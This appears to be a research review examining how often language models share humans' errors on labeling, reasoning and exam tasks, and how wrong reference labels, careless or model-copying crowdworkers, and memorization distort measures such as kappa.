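Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models two-choice questions about everyday situations. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People correctly answered "colder" 79% of the time, but when the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% answered correctly. The models' accuracy also changed when objects that shouldn't affect the answer were swapped, and the accuracy of Google's gemma-4-12b correlated moderately with people's (r = 0.40).

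The stove is a misleading cue, and stew seems to strengthen it. But when almost everyone rejects the answer the researchers count as correct, people may have understood the question differently. Some may have assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew.

Inattention doesn't explain all the human errors. The researchers repeated questions later in the session for a second group of 70 people, and those who got a question wrong the first time had 3.8 times the odds of getting it wrong again. Some may have repeated an answer they remembered, but random lapses would not produce such consistency.

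The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models by studying attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Some heads affected the answer mainly when an irrelevant object changed, such as a painting to a mountain, and others mainly when a relevant relation changed, such as north to south. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant objects reduced the models' similarity to people much more than switching off the others. This is direct evidence that sensitivity to content helps cause the humanlike pattern in these models. However, switching off those heads also reduced accuracy more, so part of the lost similarity may reflect general damage. Researchers can't do the same experiment on people, so we don't know whether the human errors have a similar cause.

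Researchers can also ask a model to write down how it understands the premises. Ozeki and colleagues had GPT-4 translate 90 English syllogisms into logical notation before answering. It translated 87 correctly but got only 83% of the answers right, so most of its errors must have come after the translation. When it translated into the language of sets, one of its mistakes was to treat "all animals are tomatoes" as if the two sets were identical. People make the same mistake when they reverse a premise.

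In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rules behind wrong answers to these puzzles. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a program for the correct rule to make it produce that answer. This worked for about half of the wrong answers from people and from reasoning models. Both groups tended to use rules that were too simple or that fit only some of the examples. One human answer matched a program that picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that fit the first two examples but not the third.

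These errors are similar in kind, but people and models may not give the same wrong answers to the same puzzles. Even if both produced the same wrong grid, we couldn't be sure they did so for the same reason, because the researchers typically found two different programs that could have produced a given human error.

### How often the wrong answers match

Few studies count how often people and language models choose the same wrong answer. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared their choices on 3,202 school and college-style test questions, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. When models were given lettered options and chose wrongly, they picked the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options.

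We estimate that students who err pick the most common wrong option roughly 55% of the time, about as often as the models did. The estimate comes from the study's scores for how popular each model's wrong choices were relative to the most popular wrong option. If a model and a randomly chosen student both got a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer a little over 40% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' study, which used different questions, the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the four-option questions both got wrong.

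The result also depends on how researchers elicit the answer. When choosing among lettered options, Qwen-72B, the largest model tested, made 435 errors and chose the students' most common wrong option in 59% of them. When researchers compared the probability the model assigned to the text of each option separately, it made 1,323 errors and chose that option in 43% of them. The students were taking tests rather than labeling data, and no comparable count seems to exist for crowdworkers or experts on multiple-choice labeling tasks.

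### Headlines and mixed crowds

On a question with two answers, a shared social belief can lead people and models to the same wrong one. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) compared people and 18 models on news headlines, half of them genuine and half altered by swapping two demographic groups. One headline might report that men were more likely than women to feel better off, or the reverse. Annotators rated how likely each headline was to be real. Someone who assumes that men do better may accept the version that fits that assumption, even if it is the altered one.

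People were right 55% of the time on average, and models 61%. Both tended to find good news more believable when it was about White people than when it was about African Americans. But some errors had causes that mainly affected either people or models. People often gave similar ratings to two headlines that reported opposite outcomes for young and old people, which the models rarely did. The models became much less accurate when the researchers asked how likely a headline was to be "fake" instead of "true".

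The researchers measured overlap with Yule's Q, which is usually much higher than kappa for the same errors. Q averaged 0.387 among people, 0.855 among models and 0.548 in mixed groups. At the average accuracies, these values correspond to kappas of roughly 0.20, 0.55 and 0.29.

The 0.548 average for mixed groups may include pairs of people and pairs of models, so it may not be the overlap between a person and a model. In a group of four people and four models, only 16 of the 28 pairs contain one of each. If the average covers all 28, Q between a person and a model is about 0.49. If the average covers every pair among the 18 models and the 40 people in the comparison, Q is about 0.66. In either case, people's errors overlapped more with the models' errors than with each other's. But accuracy was so close to guessing that many human errors were probably random, and random errors reduce the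 overlap between two people most, so this doesn't mean that people reason more like models than like other people.

The benefit of mixing people and models depended on which models the researchers included and how they combined the answers. When they chose models at random and averaged the ratings in groups of eight, mixed groups were right on 64.1% of headlines and groups of models on 65.2%. When they chose the models with the highest scores on MMLU, a widely used benchmark, mixed groups were right on 67.8% and groups of models on 65.4%. The advantage over models alone was larger when the researchers used labeled headlines to learn how much weight to give each member on age, ethnicity and gender. With these weights and randomly chosen models, mixed groups reached 77.7%, compared with 70.1% for models alone and 74.9% for people alone.

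## Does the overlap with people grow or shrink as models become more capable?

In weak-to-strong experiments, the model that stands in for the human supervisor is usually small. Burns and colleagues had models as weak as GPT-2 supervise GPT-4. Most studies that compare errors item by item have tested much stronger models, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. If overlap changes with capability, we can't assume that the error consistency (kappa) of 0.39 between Sonnet and crowdworkers also holds between a small model and crowdworkers.

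No study seems to have measured how error consistency between people and models on a labeling task changes with model size within one family. The closest evidence comes from word puzzles, school exams and competition mathematics. Some of it concerns whether models fail on the same items as people, and some concerns whether models can predict which items people will find hard. A capable model could predict people's mistakes without making them, just as a teacher can know which sums ten-year-olds will get wrong.

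### The effect of rising accuracy

Suppose a person labels 1,000 items and gets 200 wrong. We compare this person with four models that differ in accuracy but all have a kappa of 0.30 with the person.

| Model's errors | Shared errors | Shared errors by chance | Share of the person's errors that the model makes | Share of the model's errors that the person makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 146 | 80 | 73% | 37% |
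| 200 | 88 | 40 | 44% | 44% |
| 100 | 59 | 20 | 30% | 59% |
| 50 | 45 | 10 | 22% | 89% |

The number of shared errors falls by more than two-thirds, although kappa never changes. The last two columns move in opposite directions, so two researchers looking at the same models could disagree about whether overlap shrinks or grows with capability. Kappa can't stay at 0.30 indefinitely, because once a model makes fewer than about 42 errors, its kappa is below 0.30 even if the person also got every one of those items wrong.

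On the test questions that Liu and colleagues used, the larger models gave the students' most common wrong answer far less often than the smaller ones, but when they erred, they were somewhat more likely to choose it. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), got 1,781 of the 3,202 questions wrong. It chose the students' most common wrong answer in 51.6% of those cases, or about 919 questions. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, made 435 errors and chose that answer in 59.3% of them, or about 258 questions. Among Meta's Llama 3 models, the share rose from 49.2% of 1,887 errors at 1 billion parameters to 54.2% of 747 errors at 70 billion.

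The small and large models got different sets of questions wrong, so even the rise in the percentages doesn't show that larger models reason more like students. The questions a large model still gets wrong may be ones with an especially tempting wrong option. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the models on questions that all of them got wrong.

Kappa can also rise because a model becomes less erratic. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that a model repeats each time it answers a question from errors that vary between attempts. On a set of science questions, the varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters (Qwen2.5) and from 1 to 70 billion (Llama). The repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

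Suppose a model makes 100 repeated errors, 60 of which the person in our example also makes, plus 100 random slips on other items. About 16 of the slips will coincide with the person's errors, so the model and the person share 76 errors and kappa is 0.22. If a larger model makes the same repeated errors but no slips, it shares only 60 errors with the person, but kappa rises to 0.31. If the repeated errors were unrelated to what people find difficult, removing the slips would not raise kappa.

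As models become more accurate, their labels usually agree more with people's, whether or not they share more of people's mistakes. Hardy found that larger models agreed slightly more with the human scorers of children's answers, as we would expect if the models simply scored more answers correctly.

### Words that people find and models miss

In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players make words of at least four letters from seven given letters, and every word must include one specified letter. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) gave 58 of these puzzles to five Qwen3 models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They compared the words the models missed with the success rates of 10,000 players per puzzle.

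Tuck and Verma compared human difficulty with model misses using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. For the four "dense" Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, the correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.30, although the largest had eight times as many parameters as the smallest. A fifth Qwen3 model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, reached 0.36. GPT-5-mini reached 0.41 and Claude Haiku 0.42. Tuck and Verma conclude that greater size alone did not bring the models closer to human difficulty, but that whatever made the two proprietary models better at the task also made their misses more humanlike.

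However, the share of words a model finds limits how high this correlation can be. A model that finds only 10% of the words misses all of the other 90%, even though some of those are harder for people than others. If each word counts as either found or missed, and a model finds exactly the words that most people find, the correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share it finds. We calculated the last two columns below and estimated the share of words found by the 4-billion model from its overall score.

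| Model | Words found | Correlation with human difficulty | Highest possible | Share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (dense) | About 10% | 0.28–0.30 | 0.52 | About 55% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion (dense) | 23% | 0.28–0.30 | 0.73 | About 40% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (3 billion in use) | 20% | 0.36 | 0.69 | About 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 0.42 | 0.86 | About 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 0.41 | 0.81 | About 51% |

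The correlation has no clear upward trend relative to these limits. The proprietary models come no closer to their limits than the smallest Qwen3 model does, and the largest dense model is further from its limit than any other model in the table.

Some of the models' misses are plainly unlike human ones. On average, 83% of players found "loll", which appeared in three puzzles. Across 39 combinations of model and settings, the models found it in 2 of 117 attempts. Most of the combinations used Qwen3, but even if both successes came from Claude Haiku or GPT-5-mini, those two together missed the word in at least 25 of their 27 attempts. They must also have missed "data", which 91% of players found, in at least 33 of 45 attempts. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models avoid unusual letter patterns such as doubled consonants, but they did not test this explanation.

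A missing word isn't quite the same as a wrong label. Qwen3 32B listed about 13 words per puzzle when there were 47 to find on average, so it may have missed many words because it stopped early. Players could also consult hints, such as a grid of how many words began with each letter, which probably made some words look easier for people than they were.

### Predicting what students find hard

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both how hard models judge exam questions to be and which questions the models get wrong. They tested 21 models, from Llama2-7B to GPT-5, on questions from four exams. Each question had a difficulty level based on real students' results. They showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how hard it was. They also had the models take the exams without the answers, and ranked the questions by how many models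 got them wrong.

The correlations below are Spearman correlations with student difficulty. The last two columns give the percentage of questions that more than 90% of the models answered correctly.

| Exam | Prediction, average model | Prediction, GPT-4.1 | Prediction, GPT-5 | Models' own failures | Solved by nearly all models | Same, hardest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
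| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT math | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

GPT-5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-4.1 but predicted difficulty less well, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.44. The weakest models did much worse than either, with Llama2-7B at 0.04, so prediction improved with capability up to a point. GPT-5's results also varied by exam: it was the best predictor on the medical questions and one of the worst on SAT math. When the researchers averaged each model's ratings over several prompts, some of which asked it to imagine a weak, average or strong student, the correlation rose to 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for GPT-4.1. Part of the gap between them may therefore have been noise in single ratings.

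The stronger models' difficulty ratings correlated more with each other than with the questions' difficulty for students. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus" about which questions are hard, but agreement in ratings doesn't establish that the models fail on the same questions.

A model's difficulty ratings were poor predictors of which questions it got wrong. Given a question that a model got wrong and one that it got right, the model had rated the first as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even for GPT-5, the figure was 67%.

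Li and colleagues conclude that the models' failures match human difficulty even less well than their predictions do. The failures do match it less well than GPT-4.1's predictions, but about as well as the average model's predictions. The failure results are combined across all 21 models, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5's few errors are more or less like students' errors than Llama2-7B's many errors are.

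The medical exam is a poor test of overlap because the models made few errors on it. Nearly all of them solved about three-quarters of the questions, and almost as large a share of those that students found hardest. Llama2-7B scored 71% on this exam but only 40% on English reading. That is strange for a small general-purpose model and might mean it had seen some of the medical questions in training. On the other three exams, the models struggled more on the questions that students found hard and rarely did badly where students did well. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, the share that most models failed was never more than 1.3%.

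### Human difficulty inside the models

A model that doesn't fail where people fail may still carry information about what people find hard. Researchers look for this information by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads a text), to predict some property of the text. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fit probes on 60 models, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families, to predict the difficulty of problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary school students. The difficulty scores were based on the students' results.

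The probes predicted the difficulty of new problems well, and their correlation with the student-based scores rose from about 0.82 for the smallest models to 0.88 for the largest. On another set of mathematics problems, where the difficulty scores were based on language models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty, but the two sets contained different problems, so the gap may come from the problems rather than the scores.

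In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by using the same AMC questions for both. They tested two Qwen2.5-Math models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which can reason at low, medium or high effort. Probes predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the models' own success rates with only 0.40 to 0.64. A simple method that used only the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty. Much of what the probes detected could therefore be a problem's topic and wording rather than a representation of why students get it wrong.

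For GPT-OSS-20B, model difficulty matched human difficulty less closely when the model reasoned more. The correlation between human difficulty and the model difficulty predicted by the probe fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. The model also wrote more reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. This is what we would expect if the same problems were still demanding for the model but it no longer failed on them.

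The fall to 0.45 measures shared errors only indirectly, through the probe's predictions, and those predictions became less accurate. Their correlation with the model's actual success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. A model that solves more problems leaves fewer failures for a probe to learn from.

A researcher could use a probe to estimate which items people will get wrong, but would first need human results to fit the probe. The model's labels would still contain its own errors.

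### More accurate models share more errors with each other

Kim and colleagues also examined why some pairs of models give the same wrong answer more often than others. Their two sets of multiple-choice results covered 71 models on 14,042 questions and 349 models on 12,032 questions. The models included systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. They used regression to estimate how the rate of identical wrong answers depended on the models' accuracy, developer and other features.

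On the collection of 71 models, the regression implies a rate of about 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% for two that are each one standard deviation less accurate. On the larger collection, the figures are 45% and 39% for models that also have different architectures. Models from the same company had rates 2 to 7 percentage points higher, other things equal. The number of parameters made almost no difference once the regression accounted for accuracy, although two models of similar size agreed more than two of very different sizes. The study that introduced the CAPA similarity measure also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

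Accurate models may choose the same wrong answers partly because they err on different questions from weaker models. Suppose two weak models both fail the same 100 questions. On 60 of them, each model guesses among three wrong options, and on the other 40, both choose the same tempting wrong option 80% of the time. They give the same wrong answer on about 20 of the first group and 32 of the second, or 52% of the questions. If two stronger models fail only the 40 tempting questions, and both choose the tempting option just as often, they give the same wrong answer on 80% of the questions they fail. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to being right.

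This overlap misleads researchers who use one model to grade another. A judge model that compares answers with its own counts a shared wrong answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

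These results do not show that accurate models are converging with people. Kim and colleagues used answer keys to identify wrong answers, but their multiple-choice data included no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Suppose a person makes 200 errors on 1,000 items. Two older models also make 200 errors each, and each shares 88 with the person and 88 with the other model. Two newer models make only 100 errors each. They share 80 with each other, but each shares only 20 with the person, the number expected by chance. In this example, kappa between the models rises from 0.30 to 0.78, while kappa between each model and the person falls from 0.30 to 0.

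If models converge because they all learn the same popular misconceptions from human text, they should also share more errors with people, but similar training methods could instead lead them to share errors that no person would make. Studdiford and Lupyan found that language models were remarkably consistent in which everyday reasoning questions they got right and wrong, and some of their shared errors were also common among people. But the Spelling Bee models shared a blind spot for "loll" that people did not have.

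### Small models and weakened large ones

A researcher might ask a large model to imitate a weaker supervisor instead of using a small model as a stand-in. Li and colleagues tried the simplest version of this, telling their models to answer as a student with limited mastery of the subject. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on English reading fell from 95.8% to 95.7%, but GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8% to 91.5%. The researchers did not show the models examples of students' errors or train them on students' answers, either of which might have worked better.

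The effect of capability on errors is also hard to isolate, because models that differ in accuracy usually differ in other ways. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish people's errors on colored-grid puzzles from those of each model. They caution against attributing differences between models to accuracy alone, since reasoning effort and the number of errors available to train the classifiers varied with accuracy.

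One way to limit this problem is to choose a stand-in whose accuracy matches that of the people it represents. In Liu and colleagues' data, students answered 60.5% of questions correctly on average, close to Llama-3.1-8B (60.7%) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (59.1%). When these models erred, they chose the students' most common wrong option 51% and 54% of the time, respectively. We estimate that the students themselves did so 55% of the time. This is encouraging for small stand-ins, but it concerns only which wrong answer they choose. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the models failed on the questions that students failed.

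## How can the reference labels or the crowd distort the measured overlap?

Liu and colleagues could count the errors of students and models only because every question had an answer key. If a key or other reference labels contain mistakes, correct answers that humans and models share can be counted as shared errors, and real shared errors can be missed. Crowdworkers can also distort the measured overlap if some of them answer at random or copy from a model.

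### Wrong reference labels

The 1,000-item example has two possible labels per item and assumes that every reference label is correct. If 50 of the reference labels are wrong, the effect on the joint outcome table depends on which items they belong to.

| Items with a wrong reference label | Both counted right | Only the person counted right | Only the model counted right | Neither counted right | Kappa |
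|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 60 | 110 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 50 that both got right | 690 | 60 | 110 | 140 | 0.51 |
| 50 that both got wrong | 790 | 60 | 110 | 40 | 0.23 |
| 50 that only the model got right | 740 | 110 | 60 | 90 | 0.41 |

In the second row, the person and the model both gave the correct label, but the table counts 50 false shared errors. These would also count as the same wrong answer, even on a task with many possible labels, because both gave the one correct label. In the third row, the reference has the same mistake as the person and the model, so the table omits 50 real shared errors.

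In the last row, the person gave the same wrong answer as the reference, so the model's 50 correct answers count as errors that only it made. Kappa happens to stay the same with these numbers, but the model now looks less accurate than the person (80% compared with 85%) when it is actually more accurate. The person also appears to share only 45% of the model's errors, when the real figure is 60%.

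If the 50 wrong labels fell at random, about 37 of them would be on items that both annotators got right, and kappa would rise to 0.48. If the person and the model never made a mistake, they would seem to share every error, and kappa would be 1. Real label errors are probably not random, though, because people usually make them and tend to do so on items that other people also find hard. This makes the cases in the third and fourth rows more likely than they would be by chance.

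### How often models expose wrong labels

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, sampled 160 items from each of four datasets about whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers re-examined the items on which the combined answer of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 disagreed with the original label, without seeing either one. They found wrong labels on 6.2% to 21.2% of the items, depending on the dataset. For example, one source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the original label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent".

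The published percentages imply that the models disagreed with about 182 of the 640 labels, and that about 84 of those 182 were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so any mistake the annotators and models shared stayed in the corrected labels. Against those labels, the original annotators made about 84 errors and the models about 98, with none in common. Kappa is about −0.16, but the method would produce zero shared errors whatever the true overlap was.

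Later audits have the same difficulty to varying degrees. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* is about deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models flagged 363 of 4,917 items, and human reviewers changed the labels of 211 of those (58%). It is unknown how many of the other 4,554 labels are wrong.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of test questions to flag suspicious labels. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The unflagged items can still contain more problems in total because there are more of them. If a benchmark had 10,000 items and the method flagged 300, those rates would give 243 problems among the flagged items and 291 among the rest.

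Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Across the image benchmarks in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images whose labels had been flagged as wrong. Any overlap between those errors and a person's would reflect the benchmark's labels as much as the models.

A disputed label may still be correct. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) manually checked three questions on which models disagreed with the answer key, and found independent evidence of an error in the key for only one. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physics PhD students decided whether the benchmark, the grader or the model was at fault for each of 250 rejected answers. Two students reviewed 196 of the answers and disagreed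 on 56. In 22 of those cases, one blamed the model and the other did not.

### Separating accuracy from shared error

Researchers who label new data often know how often a model agrees with a human reference, but not how often it is right. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, propose a framework for this problem in management research. Their version of April 2026 divides the agreement between model and reference, R, into three parts:

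R = aT + b + J

T is the model's true accuracy. If the human reference is wrong on a share e of the items and there are K possible labels, then a = (1 − e) − e/(K − 1) and b = e/(K − 1).

The first two terms, aT + b, are the agreement expected if the model's errors were independent of the reference's errors. Under independence, both are right on a fraction T(1 − e) of the items and both choose the same wrong label on a fraction (1 − T)e/(K − 1), which add up to aT + b. The remaining term, J, is the co-labeling covariance, the agreement beyond what independence would produce. The formula assumes that the reference is equally likely to be wrong whatever the correct label is, and that each wrong label is equally likely.

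If we treat the person's labels as the reference in the 1,000-item example, e is 0.2 and K is 2, so a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. With T at 0.85, the expected agreement under independence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 = 0.71. The observed agreement is 0.83, so J is 0.12. Half of J comes from 60 shared errors beyond the number expected by chance, and the other half comes from 60 extra items that both the person and the model got right. On a task with two labels, J is the numerator of error consistency, which is 0.12 / 0.29 = 0.41, as before.

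J can lead a researcher to choose the wrong model. The first model makes 150 errors but agrees with the person on 83% of items. A second model that made no errors would agree with the person on only 80%, because the person is wrong on the other 20%. A researcher who picked the model with the higher agreement would choose the first.

The example also shows that a model must share some of an annotator's errors if it agrees with the annotator more often than the annotator is right. Researchers can use this as a test only if they know how often the annotator is right.

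### Evidence from experts and a crowd

Cheng and colleagues compared two groups of human annotators on six tasks. Their "experts" were three undergraduate research assistants who had helped write the labeling instructions. Their "crowd" was three other research assistants who received the finished instructions, not workers from an online platform.

The largest contrast Cheng and colleagues describe was on dialog intent, where annotators label the purpose of each utterance in a customer-service conversation, such as asking a question or making a complaint. The average label kappa was 0.61 among the experts and 0.23 among the crowd, yet most of the models agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. They interpret this as a sign of positive J, meaning that the models and the crowd made the same mistakes.

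The interpretation is plausible, because inconsistent labels are normally harder to match. But the experts had settled many cases in discussion, while the crowd and the models had only the written instructions. Some "mistakes" shared by the crowd and the models may be reasonable readings of instructions that left out part of what the experts had agreed on.

The choice of human reference affected the models' measured agreement much more on some tasks than on others. When the researchers gradually replaced expert labels with crowd labels, agreement changed quickly on dialog intent and on whether a product description conveys a sense of connectedness, but hardly changed on business proposals and product reviews. Workers from a real platform may behave differently. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, such workers agreed with trained coders less than the models did.

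### Testing the estimates of J

Cheng and colleagues estimated J from the items on which all three experts gave the same label, and treated that label as correct. They used a model's accuracy on those items as T, and estimated e from how often individual experts disagreed with the majority vote. The table shows the results for the best model on each task.

| Task | Items with unanimous experts | T, from those items | R, from all items | J |
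|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of business proposal | 50 of 109 | 86.0% | 69.7% | −0.013 |
| Attributes in product reviews | 64 of 180 | 67.2% | 49.4% | −0.006 |
| Dialog intent | 84 of 195 | 67.9% | 45.0% | −0.074 |
| Breakdowns in dialog | 137 of 195 | 94.1% | 85.6% | 0.005 |
| Whether a description conveys connectedness | 107 of 120 | 91.6% | 86.7% | −0.010 |
| Kind of connectedness | 43 of 120 | 72.1% | 35.8% | −0.118 |

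J is within about 0.01 of zero on four of the six tasks. Cheng and colleagues name dialog intent as one of the four, but J for that task is −0.074 in their own figures, and the fourth task in that range is product reviews. They conclude that the models' agreement with the experts reflects accuracy more than shared error.

The weak point is T, because items on which three experts agree are probably easier than the rest, so a model's accuracy on them is likely to be higher than its accuracy overall. If T is too high, J comes out too low. The two clearly negative values of J suggest that this happened, since it would be odd for a model and the experts to agree less than they would if their errors were independent. On dialog intent, J would be zero if the model were right on 58% of all items instead of 68%, and positive if it were right on fewer.

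The same bias could make a large J look like zero. Take the earlier example of 200 hard and 800 easy items, in which each of three people errs on 80% of the hard items and 5% of the easy ones, and the model on 55% and 5%. The true J between the model and the majority vote is then 0.14. We can now apply the method of Cheng and colleagues to the same data:

- The three people agree on 790 items, including about 102 on which all three are wrong. The model matches their label on 90% of the 790, so T appears to be 0.90. It is really 0.85.
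- Individuals depart from the majority vote 7% of the time, so e appears to be 0.07. The vote is really wrong on 18.5% of items.

With these values, the formula gives a J of only 0.02. This is a severe case because most people get the hard items wrong, and the estimate would be closer to the truth if most got them right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that T may be too high, but they describe their values as upper bounds on the size of J. A downward-biased estimate can't rule out a larger positive J.

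Unanimous annotators can be wrong. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that high agreement can hide superficial judgements and shared biases. Nahum and colleagues had three crowdworkers label 400 of their items. Of the items all three called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. Experts who have discussed the rules at length should do better, but they could all learn the same mistake from those discussions.

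### Careless crowdworkers

Careless answers usually make the overlap look smaller than it is. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models decide whether "they" is singular or plural, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. Nahum and colleagues rejected 1,163 of 2,363 submissions, mostly for missing, copied or contradictory explanations. The workers whose answers they kept still agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07.

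Suppose the person in the 1,000-item example labels a random 30% of the items by coin toss. The person now makes 290 errors instead of 200, but shares about 86 with the model instead of 90. Kappa falls from 0.41 to 0.24, although neither the model nor the person's understanding of the task has changed.

Screening workers can restore the overlap, but removing those who disagree with known answers will also remove some who tried hard and misunderstood the task. If the model misunderstands it in the same way, the screening removes genuine shared errors along with the noise.

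### Crowdworkers who consult models

Copying from a model has the opposite effect, because it makes people look more like models than they are. The available rates of copying are mostly for written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that seemed to come from language models. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had.

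These figures count the researchers who noticed the problem and don't measure how many workers used language models. The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and only five of the 44 researchers used automated detection tools. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates of use among workers. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific reported using them for open-ended questions.

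None of these rates measures how often workers consult a model before choosing a label. Clicking on a label takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so workers have less reason to ask a model for help. But researchers would also be less likely to notice a copied label, because it has no writing style to recognize.

Even a moderate rate of copying would distort the comparison. Suppose a third of workers copy every label from the model under study, and the other two-thirds make errors independent of the model's and of each other's. Copiers have a kappa of 1 with the model and everyone else has a kappa of 0, so the average worker-model kappa is 0.33. Two workers have a kappa of 1 if both are copiers, which is true of one pair in nine, and 0 otherwise, so the human-human baseline is only 0.11. The model would seem three times as similar to people as they are to each other, even though the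 workers who did their own labeling share errors with it only by chance.

If the workers used a different model, the effect would be smaller but probably not zero, since models share many errors. The overlap can also rise without workers copying everything. In the study by Shi and colleagues, merely seeing Sonnet's suggestions raised the overlap considerably for crowdworkers.

Workers who copied answers from the same capable model would agree with each other. The near-random agreement among Nahum and colleagues' crowdworkers is therefore some evidence that few of them did this. The researchers had also disabled the usual ways of copying text from the task page.

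### Models that have learned the reference labels

Researchers can also train a model on human labels from the same datasets they later use to score it. Nahum and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on the original labels of other items from their four datasets. They ranked nine models by how well each separated consistent from inconsistent texts (ROC AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When they corrected the test labels, DeBERTa fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. GPT-4, which they had not trained on these datasets, rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first.

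DeBERTa probably learned some of the original annotators' mistakes along with the task. In a related experiment, training improved when researchers reversed the training labels that other models had most confidently disputed. A model trained on uncorrected labels may therefore share many errors with the people who supplied them, without being similar to people in general.

A model may also have memorized the reference labels for the test items themselves, which can reduce the measured overlap. Suppose the labels in the 1,000-item example are correct and the model has memorized a random half of them. It now makes 75 errors instead of 150 and shares 45 with the person instead of 90, so kappa falls from 0.41 to 0.24. If some memorized labels are wrong, the model repeats those mistakes, but they count as correct answers.

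Cheng and colleagues may have found a case of memorization. On a task about whether tweets criticize scientific papers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a label kappa of 0.76 with the human reference, while 11 other models scored between 0.47 and 0.58. The researchers suspect that Gemini had seen the public dataset in training, but they did not test this.

Correcting the labels and scoring the model again can test for memorization, because a model that had memorized the old labels should do worse. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, 211 items had their labels changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from wrong to right on 190 of them and from right to wrong on only 5, so it wasn't repeating the old labels on those items. But the items came from a list of labels that a panel of models had disputed. If the models had memorized a wrong label, they would probably have agreed with it, and the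 item would not have reached the reviewers.

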